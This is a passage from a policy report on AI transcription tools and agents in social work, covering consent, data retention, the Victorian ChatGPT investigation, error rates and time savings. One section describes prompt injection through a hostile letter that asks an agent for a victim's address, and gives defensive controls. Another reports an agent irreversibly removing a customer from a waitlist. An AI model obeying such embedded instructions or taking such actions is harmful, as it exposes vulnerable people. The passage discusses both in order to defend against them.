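Teresa's interests and Caio's may conflict, but Caio's safety doesn't depend on the recording. If Teresa refuses to be recorded, the inquiry still goes ahead and Hanley writes more of her notes by hand. A partner in the room is a greater worry, because Teresa may agree because he is watching, or say nothing about him because the phone is on. Hanley should ask for her consent when they are alone, and ask again before the conversation turns to him. He also has to know that the phone is recording him.

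Dumfries and Galloway asks for people's consent in their homes, but at office meetings, such as those that plan a child's care, it only informs them, citing public task as its legal basis. A parent facing six professionals is under more pressure than she was at home, so there is at least as much reason to let her refuse. Croydon and Lambeth do not use the tool if anyone at a meeting objects at the start, which also lets other attendees, such as a grandmother or teacher, refuse.

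### A person in acute crisis

Suppose Teresa has a brother, Paulo, who becomes convinced that his neighbours are listening through the walls. He has stopped eating, and a crisis worker comes to the house. Social workers in adult care told the Ada Lovelace Institute that conversations about consent often felt redundant in such situations. They also said they would not use the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because a recording would distress them.

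Paulo may be unable to decide about the recorder tonight but able to on Thursday. Nobody needs to decide for him in the meantime, because he needs help urgently but using the recorder can wait. The worker can still write down whatever the service needs to keep him safe, because its safeguarding duties are the basis for those notes. LOTI limits the "vital interests" ground to immediate risks to life or of serious harm, for example when a paramedic needs to be told that an unconscious employee has epilepsy.

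Without a recording, a worker has to rely on notes in a crisis, when there is the least time to write. A second worker can take them, or the first can write them up straight afterwards. If Odete begs the worker to record Paulo so that doctors will see how ill he is, her fear is understandable, but she would be gathering evidence against him. On a hospital ward or in a shared house, the phone would also record strangers. If a crisis line records every call automatically, the service should say so in one sentence and keep the audio out of any AI tool until the caller is well enough to be asked for consent.

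### What carers made of AI notes

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested how fair a social work assessment looks to people who know the care system when notes are taken in different ways. They analysed answers from 1,102 carers in England, recruited through an online panel, after excluding 25 who failed an attention check. Each carer read one of three accounts of a social worker assessing Alex, who has mobility problems and starts to cry during the conversation. In the first, the social worker types notes. In the second, software records the conversation and summarises it with AI, and the social worker corrects the summary. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it.

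The carers then rated nine aspects of fairness. The scores below are net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Human notes | Reviewed AI notes | Unreviewed AI notes | Did reviewed AI do as well as human notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let Alex express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 | Yes |
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 | Yes |
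| aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 56.8 | 44.7 | −4.1 | Yes |
| gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 | Yes |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 | Yes |
| was impartial | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 | Yes |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 | No |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 | No |
| collected only the minimum information | 18.4 | 8.5 | 15.0 | No |

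"Yes" means only that the average ratings did not differ significantly. On control, reviewed AI notes still scored 12.5 points lower. Even so, checking the summary reversed most of the drop in perceived fairness, but it left a 37-point gap on privacy.

Meers and colleagues found four types of attitude in the carers' written comments. Enthusiasts thought the tools would improve assessments but still wanted a person involved. Cautious adopters accepted the tools on conditions, chiefly that a human makes the decision and that the client consents and can see and correct the summary. Pragmatists had doubts but considered the tools inevitable in an overstretched service. The resistant objected to AI in social care in particular, because they thought it would miss emotion and body language. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that most commenters were cautious adopters.

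The experiment's sample was not representative, and only 10% of the carers had been through a needs assessment of their own. They were judging a stranger's meeting and had nothing to lose. An adult's care assessment is also very different from an inquiry into a child's bruise. Both AI accounts add an audio recording, so the carers may have disliked being recorded more than they disliked the AI. Nobody in any of the accounts tells Alex about the software or asks permission, and the privacy score might have been higher if someone had. Meers and his colleagues are planning an experiment on what matters to people when they consent.

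Polling on health care suggests that people want to be asked for consent. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about AI scribes and ask for consent before using them. Disabled people were more likely to be sceptical. The poll covered 4,039 adults, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026).

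### Five steps

1. **Give notice the client can understand.** NHS England offers staff a short script, which explains that the tool takes notes and that the professional will check them. It doesn't mention that the client can refuse. Hanley could say: "I'd like my phone to record us and a computer program to draft my notes. I'll check them. You can say no, now or later, and I'll write by hand. Nobody will hold it against you." Teresa should hear this in Portuguese. For a child, LOTI suggests that the social worker may need to sit down and read the privacy notice with them. If an agent will also search the file or fill in forms, Hanley should say so, and say what sensitive facts it might infer, as the ICO recommends according to NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*.

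2. **Offer an equally good service without the tool.** NHS England tells staff to explain how an objection might affect care, for example by leaving less time to talk. To Teresa that would sound like a threat. The county should instead give workers extra time for clients who refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard of managers who set a number of people to see each week because staff now had the tool. A worker with such a target loses time with every refusal and has a reason to talk clients out of it.

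3. **Record the refusal.** The entry should show the date and whether the client refused the recording, the AI or both, and should not ask for a reason. It should also block the tool where possible. If a refusal exists only in Hanley's memory, it disappears when she goes on leave.

4. **Give a later chance to change the answer.** Croydon asks again each time it uses the tool, which suits people who have agreed. Asking someone who has refused at every visit wears her down. Hanley can tell her once that she may change her mind, and then leave it to her.

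5. **Bring in an advocate where the client needs one.** In England, the Care Act 2014 requires councils to arrange an independent advocate for an adult who would have substantial difficulty taking part in an assessment and has no suitable person to help. The ICO's *Creating care records* suggests directing children to an advocacy service or a trusted adult for help with their data rights. Teresa's lawyer can advise her. The recorder stays off until the advocate arrives, but the visit need not wait.

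### Can safeguards stand in for consent?

The argument for relying on safeguards is that consent least protects the people most at risk, such as Lia. Human review and limits on access protect her without requiring anything from her, including consent. Nobody asked Teresa to consent to Hanley's handwritten notes either. A signed consent form can even make matters worse if the agency treats it as proof that the client accepted the risk.

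But the agency runs all of these safeguards itself, often under the same pressure that led it to buy the tool. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study checked drafts line by line, while others spent two minutes on them. Refusing is the one protection Teresa can use without trusting anyone else to do their job. Review also doesn't resolve every objection. Even an accurate summary of Alex's assessment comes from a recording of Alex in tears, which may be why checking improved the privacy score so little.

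Safeguards should replace consent as the legal ground, because consent was never a sound one, but clients should still be able to refuse a recorder. An agency can easily offer that choice as long as its staff can still write notes. Refusal is harder to offer when AI works on existing files, because an agency can't easily keep one family's file out of a system that everyone uses. Those clients depend almost entirely on the safeguards for protection, which is another reason to keep file summaries at "draft".

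Agencies should be careful about assuming that a low refusal rate means clients are content. Dumfries and Galloway was pleasantly surprised by how little opposition it met, and its staff may simply have explained the tool well. A county could compare the refusal rate of families under inquiry with that of people who came to it for help. If the families under inquiry refuse much less often, they may be afraid to refuse.

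## Limiting what the agent can see and keep

To limit access and storage, the county has to know where Teresa's words go after Hanley starts recording. Several organisations may handle them before a note reaches the file.

### From the kitchen table to the case file

English councils that use Magic Notes have published descriptions of this path. According to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, staff record on a council device and the audio goes to the UK cloud of Beam, which sells the product. Models from OpenAI and the speech-recognition company Deepgram produce a transcript and a summary, which the worker edits and enters in the case system. West Berkshire Council uses OpenAI's model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Microsoft may also handle the text.

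A recording can hold much more than the worker came to ask about. Swindon Borough Council's *Use of Magic Notes* lists relatives' contact details, bank details, health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation among the information that may be recorded. If Hanley's county bought a similar tool and Teresa mentioned the refuge where her sister is hiding from a violent husband, the recording would include that too.

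| Stop | Who holds the data | For how long | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley's phone | The county | Until the upload, if the app then deletes its copy | Caio's voice as he tells Hanley about home |
| Transcription service | The supplier and its subcontractors | 30 to 90 days at the councils below | The address of the refuge |
| Language model | The company that runs the model | As long as its contract allows | The same words, now easy to search |
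| Draft | The supplier, and perhaps Hanley's phone or laptop | Until the supplier's deletion date | Mistakes nobody has corrected, such as "grabbed him" |
| Case system | The county | Years | The name of the teacher who reported Teresa |
| Logs and backups | Potentially all of them | Sometimes longer than the original | Which families are under inquiry |

Councils using the same company's product set very different deletion periods. Tameside Council's *Children's Services Magic Notes Privacy Notice* (2025) and Cornwall Council's *Privacy notice use of Beam Notes* both set 30 days. The period is 40 days at Nottinghamshire County Council, 52 in Kent County Council's *Beam Magic Notes privacy notice*, 70 at Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council and 90 at Bedford Borough Council, which also promises to clear the backups within a set cycle. This range suggests that the software doesn't need any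 particular period and that councils can negotiate a shorter one.

Hosting a tool on domestic servers does not guarantee that records stay in the country. Nottinghamshire's tool runs on UK servers, but the council reserves the right to transfer records overseas for operational purposes.

Clients may hear little of this. In its leaflet *What is Magic Notes*, Sandwell Council compares the tool to a professional minute taker and assures clients that the conversation "doesn't get shared". This probably means that other people won't hear the recording, but few clients would guess from it that outside companies process what they say.

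### The Victorian investigation

A county can control this path only if Hanley uses the tool it bought. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child-protection worker used ChatGPT instead. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

Around September 2023 the worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court on whether a young child needed protection. The parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child under interim orders. The worker's manager approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing noticed its strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew it and submitted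 a new one.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. OVIC found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and sensitive details about the mother, father, carer and child. The evidence was circumstantial. Names appeared throughout the passages that looked like ChatGPT's work, and colleagues indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them the tool. OVIC also doubted that someone trying to save time would have taken out every name and then put it back. Nobody could check what the worker had entered, because the department's logs recorded who had visited the website but not what they had typed.

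The worst mistake involved a doll that, according to the report, the father had used for sexual purposes. A later passage listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development. This made the parents look safer than they were. The mistake did not change any decision about the child, according to OVIC, but only the lawyer's reading of the report stopped the court from relying on it at the next hearing.

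How far the practice had spread is less clear. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. That figure is rough, because the signs included American spelling and overly positive descriptions, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a passage came from software or from poor practice. ChatGPT did not seem to affect the assessment of risk as badly in any of the other cases. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, though perhaps not for casework. The chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

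OVIC decided that policy and guidance alone could not manage the risk in child protection. In September 2024 it ordered the department to:

- forbid child-protection staff to use web-based AI text tools for work
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and look regularly for new ones to block
- keep the same staff off Microsoft 365 Copilot
- report four times, the last in September 2026, on how well these measures worked.

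The department accepted that it had breached the state's rules on data quality and security, but called the case isolated. OVIC disputed the department's statement that the investigation had not found any staff using AI to write content for sensitive work.

The following month, a member of the state's upper house questioned the Minister for Children about the order (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024). The department has since told the organisations it funds not to put client information or case notes into public AI tools (DFFH, *Funded organisations and data security*). OVIC's order required the blocks only until 5 November 2026. But OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), which covers the whole public sector, still treats entering personal information into such tools as a likely breach of privacy law.

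The worker wanted to save time and make reports look more professional, as many caseworkers do. An agency that blocks ChatGPT without offering an approved tool or more time to write should expect some of them to use it on their own phones, where the agency's logs won't record it.

### How an agent differs from a typist

An approved tool can still expose a family if it has access to too much information. A typist who writes up Hanley's recording hears one conversation and returns one document, whereas an agent with access to the case system can search thousands of files, combine what it finds and send the result to someone else.

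Suppose Hanley asks an agent which relatives could look after Caio and Lia. The agent finds Teresa's sister in another family's file and adds her and the address of the refuge to a plan that goes to everyone involved. Nobody meant to open that file, and each step looked helpful.

Agents also bring up files left exposed by old mistakes in permissions. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) gives the example of a manager who asks an AI tool for documents about performance reviews and receives colleagues' completed reviews, because the permissions were set wrongly. Such errors are among the most common causes of the data breaches reported to OVIC. A badly protected folder may do no harm for years if nobody looks in it, but an agent may open it the first time someone asks about its contents.

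An agent that can change records may also harm people other than the client it is helping. In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change, according to ABC News. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) used the report to illustrate its own warnings about agents. An agent managing Hanley's diary could similarly cancel another family's visit to make room for the Duartes.

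### When a document misdirects the agent

Agencies receive letters and emails from people who may want to mislead them. A caseworker reading a letter from Lia's father can tell that an instruction in it is not from her own manager. A language model receives the agency's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Someone can therefore change what the agent does by putting instructions in a document, an attack known as prompt injection.

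*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent such attacks. Filters for suspicious phrases don't solve the problem, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

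If Teresa had left Lia's father and moved, he could send the agency an ordinary-looking letter with a hidden request for her new address. To comply, an agent would need his letter, her file and a way to send a reply. The county can stop this attack by making sure no agent has all three at once.

David C recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule taken from a public exchange between two software developers. Lia's father can't open Teresa's file, so an agent reading his letter shouldn't be able to either. The rule is somewhat inconvenient, because Hanley would have to match the letter to the file herself.

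### Controls and their costs

In ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent for Teresa's SNAP form, which contains her income and address. It might still allow a tool that only drafts text, because the agencies treat that as a different kind of system. The advice is stricter than the ceilings proposed earlier for each task. A county that still wants an agent to help with the form should at least be able to show that the agent can open very little and can send nothing without approval.

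**Giving the agent access to one case at a time** is the most valuable of the limits, because it also contains the damage from most other failures. The agent should receive access to the Duartes' file when a task starts and lose it when the task ends. The system should check permission each time the agent opens something, since the six agencies warn that attackers can exploit a permission checked only at start-up. With this limit, the agent will miss connections between families, some of which matter. If a man who has just moved in with Teresa appears in another child's file, Hanley needs to know. She can search for him in other files herself and record her reason.

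**Separate agents for reading and writing.** The six agencies suggest giving permission to read and permission to write to different agents, with strict boundaries between them. One agent could read incoming letters and pass on only fixed details, such as the sender and date, to another that can update the file. Free text could contain a hidden instruction. This costs more to build and makes the agents less flexible. Australia's security manual used to recommend that AI applications flag actions the organisation had defined as risky. Since ASD's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), it has recommended human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. For a county, that should include sending anything about a client outside the agency.

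**Redaction.** Software can replace names with codes before the text goes to an outside company. But OVIC notes that removing names doesn't always hide who people are, because readers can combine the remaining details with other information. In a small town, a nine-year-old with a Portuguese-speaking mother and a grandmother with dementia is easy to recognise. Removing those details too would make the note of little use to Hanley. Codes can also cause mistakes if the software confuses two people, for example by attributing a bruise to Caio when the note says it was on a classmate he mentioned.

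**Models on the agency's own machines.** A research team in Toronto ran a model locally, which keeps client data away from an outside model company. An agency that does this has to buy the hardware, employ people who can secure it, and choose among fewer models. Many small charities could not afford this. Running the model locally also doesn't stop an agent from reading the wrong family's file.

Deleting recordings quickly limits what a leak can reveal, but it also destroys evidence. With a 30-day limit, the recording that could show that Teresa grabbed *for* Caio would be deleted well before the three-month review. Kent allows deletion even sooner, once the worker has uploaded the information to the case record. It would be better to show Teresa the note before the deletion date and keep the audio if she disputes it.

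Logs make this harder. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot an attack, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Such a log would contain another copy of what Caio said. The county could delete the full text along with the audio, but keep for several years a list of the files the agent opened and the messages it sent. If someone discovered an attack after the deletion, investigators would know which files the agent had opened but not what had misdirected it.

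**A ban on training.** The contract should prevent the supplier and its subcontractors from training models on client data or using it for "improvement", which can mean much the same. For example, Tandem Health's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), for a note-taking tool used in health care, says the company removes names, addresses and similar identifiers after 30 days but keeps the rest until the contract ends, and may use it for statistics and to improve the product. A complete ban also has a drawback for clients, because a tool that never learns from conversations like Teresa's may go on mishearing people who speak English as a second language. The supplier could instead pay volunteers for recordings. The county will find it hard to check that the supplier is obeying the ban, so it should ask for a right to audit.

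The agency should write a **data-protection impact assessment** before it buys the tool, while it can still decide not to. OVIC thinks one assessment for a whole AI product is unlikely to be enough and wants a separate one for each use or business unit. It also accepts that some units may be too high-risk to use the tool at all. In Hanley's county, an assessment of visit recordings would therefore not cover an agent that searches files, even if the same supplier later added it at no charge. Writing several assessments takes staff time and delays the tool, and they soon go out of date if nobody reviews them. Camden Council, in London, published its full assessment, *Magic Notes AI and Access Notes Pilot*, and mentions it in its notice to clients, *Adult Social Care use of Beam/Magic Notes*. Publication lets an advice charity or a client's lawyer challenge the council's reasoning, which few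 clients could do alone.

### Later uses of the data

Even if nobody leaks or steals the data, another part of government may ask for it. Victoria's privacy law generally lets an organisation use or share personal information only for the purpose it was collected for, with exceptions. OVIC, the state's information commissioner, warns that AI tools make this limit harder to respect, because a worker may be given a fact from a file she has never seen and not know why it was recorded.

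Governments have often used benefits data to look for fraud. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked benefits, tax, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud, until a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind it violated the right to private life. In May 2025 the US Department of Agriculture told states to hand over personal data on SNAP applicants and recipients, citing fraud and waste. A group of states sued, and that October a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand for those states.

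Police have also used child-welfare data. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had used school grades and child-welfare histories to list children it thought might become criminals. Having been abused could count towards a child being listed.

In June 2025, the Associated Press reported that US officials had given immigration authorities at the Department of Homeland Security personal data on people enrolled in Medicaid in several states, including their immigration status. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

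None of these cases required an AI agent, and most relied on data that agencies already held in structured fields. Transcripts and agents could extend such uses to things people mention in passing. Suppose Teresa tells Hanley that her brother Paulo has overstayed his visa. Hanley would probably leave this out of a handwritten note, because it has nothing to do with Caio's bruise. A transcript would include it, and an agent could later search every transcript for similar remarks.

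The county should therefore keep such details out of the case record unless the service needs them, and block searches across all clients except for purposes it has approved in writing. Its contract should require the supplier to refer any outside request for data to the county's lawyers, as far as the law allows. The county may still have to obey a court order, but it can't hand over a recording it has deleted under its normal schedule. These limits also affect whether people seek help, since Teresa may not apply for SNAP if she thinks the form could lead immigration officers to her brother.

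## Drafting and checking case notes

Hanley's note of what Teresa said can be wrong even if limits on access and storage keep Teresa's words from the wrong people. Mistakes can enter at every step between the conversation and Hanley's signature.

### From speech to a signed note

A speech-recognition model first transcribes the recording. It fills in unclear audio with likely words, so its mistakes often look plausible. These tools work best in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German, and cope poorly with strong accents and technical language, according to Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the Department for Education.

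Coram (2025), a children's charity, reported that transcripts in Kingston's pilot were more than 96% accurate, against a target of 85%. If that figure counts words, the transcript of a 40-minute visit of about 6,000 words could still contain more than 200 errors. Most would do no harm, but if the transcript dropped "for" from "grabbed for", it would record a grab instead of an attempt to grab.

The tool also has to identify who is speaking. It groups stretches of speech that sound alike and gives each group a name. This is harder when remarks are short, people talk over each other or relatives have similar voices, and all three may happen during a conversation in a family's kitchen.

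A language model then writes the note, usually to fit the agency's template. It may leave out something important or add something nobody said, perhaps because the template has a heading the conversation didn't cover.

An AI summary may also change the tone of case notes, which is harder to spot. Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) describes a study in which Sam Rickman used language models to write 30,000 summaries of real case notes about more than 600 people, changing only the person's gender. Google's Gemma described a Mr Jones as "unable to access the community", while a Mrs Jones with the same notes was "able to manage her daily activities". Gemma played down women's physical and mental health needs, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women much the same. A caseworker checking Mrs Jones's summary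 would probably approve it, because the bias shows only when the two summaries are compared. Both models are now old, so a county should repeat the test on its own tool by swapping the gender in some invented cases.

Finally, Hanley edits the draft, copies it into the case system and signs it. The recording also includes her own remarks, and the model may have written up a guess she made aloud as a finding. She could easily miss this error because she agrees with the guess.

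### One visit and its draft

Suppose Hanley visits again two weeks later and, with Teresa's agreement, records the conversation. Odete is in the armchair. Hanley asks how the mornings are going. "Some mornings I can't get up," Teresa says. "My mother gives them breakfast." Odete adds, "I forget the stove sometimes." Hanley asks about school. "Caio missed Monday," Teresa says. "No, sorry, Monday was the holiday. He went every day." She has a doctor's appointment on Tuesday and fifteen dollars to last until Friday. She asks whether someone could sit with her mother in the mornings so that she can look for work. Hanley promises to ask the adult team, and remarks that Caio seems to look after people a lot.

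The tool produces this draft: "Teresa struggles to engage with the morning routine and relies on her mother for childcare. She admits to leaving the stove on. Caio missed school on Monday. Teresa has $50 until Friday and will see her doctor on Tuesday to review her medication. Caio is a young carer."

| In the draft | In the conversation | Type of error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "struggles to engage with the morning routine" | "Some mornings I can't get up" | Changed tone | Teresa said, "Some mornings I can't get up." Odete gives the children breakfast. |
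| "She admits to leaving the stove on" | Odete said it, about herself | Wrong speaker | Odete said she sometimes forgets the stove. Hanley will tell the adult team. |
| "Caio missed school on Monday" | Teresa took this back at once | Omission | Teresa said Caio went every day. Hanley will confirm with the school. |
| "$50" | Fifteen dollars | Misheard word | Teresa has $15 until Friday. |
| "to review her medication" | Nobody mentioned medication | Invention | Teresa will see her doctor on Tuesday. |
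| "Caio is a young carer" | Hanley's passing remark | Opinion recorded as fact | Hanley's impression is that Caio does a lot of looking after people. She will ask him about it. |
| Nothing | Teresa asked for someone to sit with Odete | Omission | Teresa asked for morning help with Odete so that she can look for work. |

Someone who wasn't there would find nothing odd in this draft. The sentence about the stove does the most harm, because it makes Teresa look careless and keeps the adult team from learning that a woman with dementia may be leaving the stove on with two children at home. The wrong sum could mean the family doesn't get an emergency food parcel. The draft also omits Teresa's request for help, which is the easiest error to miss because nothing in the draft shows that she asked.

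### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Much of the public evidence about such errors in real casework comes from 39 interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute conducted between spring and autumn 2025 and reported in February 2026.

Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Some were working nine to five for the first time in years. One used the time she saved to message children about their day at school, beyond the contact her statutory duties required. Neurodivergent staff found the job more manageable. Clients also benefit if these improvements persuade experienced workers to stay.

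The same people also described serious errors. One draft mentioned symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had discussed. The social worker removed the passage before the note reached the council's system. If she had missed it, a parent in Teresa's position might have had to answer questions about whether she was safe alone with her children.

In another example, a draft focused on details like the weather and the family's pets when it should have focused on the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. Even if every sentence in such a note were true, a supervisor reading it would not learn why the child was unhappy.

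Drafts also misspelt names or named the wrong people, and *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) mentions "gibberish" around names. In a child-protection file, a wrong name can attach an allegation to the wrong person. One social worker called her tool's way of referring to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. The drafts tended to be so much more formal and clinical than good practice allows that staff could recognise them at once, according to CASCAIDr. Some police forces banned the tools from meetings with social workers and children because of doubts about their accuracy.

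Everyone agreed that social workers should check the AI's drafts, but how they checked varied widely, and some of the most careful checkers saved no time. None of the social workers thought they were missing errors in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records, so at least some were probably overconfident about their checking.

### How often are the notes wrong?

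The interviews can't show how often these errors occur. Interviewees can describe only the errors that somebody noticed, and they are more likely to remember a false mention of suicide than a wrong date. Nobody counted the notes that were fine. The interviews would look the same whether the tools invented suicidal thoughts in one note in fifty or one in fifty thousand. Bruff also acknowledged this gap, which exists because councils evaluate their tools separately and mostly for efficiency.

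The most comparable error counts come from health care, where doctors use similar tools. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, some recorded in Britain and the United States and some scripted, and collected 565 notes. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to examine. Two other models then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and 618 survived. Two clinicians judged separate samples without seeing the models' verdicts.

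Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little until the supplier defines what counts as an error. For casework, a serious error could be one that might change a decision about the family or a reader's opinion of someone in it. The stove would count, but a misspelt street name usually wouldn't.

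Fox and colleagues also found a failure that existing lists of errors did not cover. In one consultation, two of the products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly taken that statement back. Teresa's correction about Monday went wrong in the same way. People often correct themselves, especially in a second language, so a county should include some corrections when it tests a tool.

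These rates may not carry over to social work, because a medical consultation usually involves fewer people than a visit to the Duartes, and a doctor covers a narrower range of topics. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed feedback from health-care staff in the United States and found safety risks from transcription errors, especially about medication and treatment, but they could not say from this feedback how large the risk was.

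Notes written without AI contain errors too. Hanley might well have forgotten Teresa's fifteen dollars by the time she sat down to type. A fair test would count the errors in both kinds of notes. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, offers a little evidence for this from South Korea. Four social workers caring for older people at home used an AI tool for two weeks. It brought up information they had missed in their interviews, and they corrected its errors. Four people are too few to establish how often either happens.

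### Do the tools save time?

The 63% saving that the Department of Health and Social Care quoted in November 2026 comes from a 2024 pilot in Swindon. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) describes it as a cut in the time social workers spent compiling assessments and logging case notes. The department called it a cut in "administrative time", which could also include emails and chasing other agencies. Swindon's narrower description fits the numbers better, because writing-up time fell from four hours to one and a half, a 62.5% cut.

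The pilot was small, with nineteen social workers trying the tool from April to June, according to Digital Watch's *AI software enhances social workers’ engagement*. The evaluation used baseline time studies and practitioner surveys, according to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*. Measuring time before and after is better than asking staff to guess, but it can't separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. For instance, Swindon's assessment conversations became shorter, which would also have left less to write up.

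In its account, the department mentions neither a comparison group nor the time spent on checking. If the hour and a half excludes checking, and a careful worker needs another hour for it, the write-up would take two and a half hours instead of four, a saving of 37.5%. That is still well worth having, but a manager who had planned for 63% would be an hour short on every assessment, and the check is the easiest step to cut.

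Other councils' figures have similar weaknesses. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, practitioners in a pilot of 20 staff reported saving around 11 hours a week. They submitted assessments and reports 65% faster, and their weekly administrative time fell by 46%. The 46% is the more useful figure, because a report can be submitted sooner without taking less work. Coram reported that the time needed to write up a supervision meeting in Kingston fell from 40 minutes to less than 10, but these meetings are internal and probably easier to summarise than a family visit.

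Dumfries and Galloway's social work director told the CELCIS webinar that staff reports and council data showed savings of up to nine hours a week. Before adopting the tool, the council had studied how its children's social workers spent their time, and it planned to repeat the study after a year of full use, which should give better evidence than staff estimates. The council had trained 1,100 people, of whom about 300 used the tool regularly. Comparing those 300 with the rest would overstate the time the tool saves, because people who save little time with it are likely to stop using it.

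Two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute evaluated Magic Notes with 91 staff in three English councils between April and September 2024. They analysed usage and feedback and interviewed 11 people. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that practitioners had to correct inaccuracies and assumptions in the drafts, which sometimes took a long time.

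Research in Practice reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 18 people, including officials, academics, developers and council managers, and holding two focus groups with practitioners and their line managers. It acknowledged that the study did not include children and families. Some users said that their work had moved from typing to checking. The report therefore recommends measuring the net time saved and finding out where that time goes. Social workers already average 45 hours a week, so much of any saving may shorten their week. That would be good for them, but it would not give families the extra time that councils often promise.

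The report contains one time audit, from North Yorkshire, where an AI search tool cut the average search for a safety plan from three minutes to ten seconds. A worker would save an hour after about 21 such searches, though fewer of them would be worthwhile if she didn't read the plans.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of these tools in social work. Shand and Morris (2026) introduced the first findings of a rapid NHS evaluation in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, with another phase to come. In late 2025, the Greater London Authority was studying Minute, a tool the UK government built for councils.

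A county could run its own trial to learn whether the tool saves time and whether its notes are worse than those written without it. Half the county's teams, chosen at random, would start using the tool six months before the rest. Managers would time the work from the end of each visit to the signed note, including the check, and add any time spent on later corrections. With clients' agreement, both groups would record some visits, and an assessor who didn't know which notes came from AI would compare the notes with the recordings.

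Some councils are making staffing plans without this evidence. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that Worcestershire is consulting on removing 22 full-time posts from children's and adult social care while expecting a transcription tool to free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. Its deputy leader said the aim was to transform services, not to remove staff. Unison, the trade union, said the posts were critical to safeguarding. The council faces a £98 million budget gap, so it may have to cut posts with or without the tool. If social workers take on the work of the lost posts, they will have less time to check drafts. Parker argues that councils should protect part of the saved time for checking. A council could do this by subtracting a fixed allowance for each note before it counts any saving.

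### Why a wrong note lasts

A wrong note spreads, as the one about the scooter did, because each writer copies from the previous one. An agent that summarises the file makes this worse. It may find the same statement in four documents, and a reader of its summary may mistake the copies for four independent sources. Statements also lose their qualifications as they are repeated. "Odete said she sometimes forgets the stove" could become "history of leaving the stove on" and then "fire risk in the home".

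If the case goes to court, the judge may trust a note because Hanley wrote it on the day, when her memory was fresh, even though software chose much of the wording. If Hanley is asked under oath why she wrote "admits", she may not remember the word. Bruff asked how much weight courts should give such records compared with ones a person wrote, and nobody has settled the question. A signature also doesn't prove that anyone read the document closely. In Victoria, a manager approved the ChatGPT-drafted court report before a lawyer spotted its flaws.

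The last person to read a case note may be the child it concerns. In England, councils must keep the case record of a child in care until 75 years after the child's birth. Adults who ask for their files may have no other account of those years. Dumfries and Galloway's director believes, probably rightly, that they will find more detail in records made since the council adopted its tool, but more detail also means more that could mislead them. If Caio reads his file at 30, he may read that his mother admitted to leaving the stove on. By then the recording will have been gone for decades, Hanley will have retired, and Caio may have nobody left to ask about it.

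### A procedure for checking

The following steps suit a note of a visit or an assessment. A two-line note that nobody answered the door needs less.

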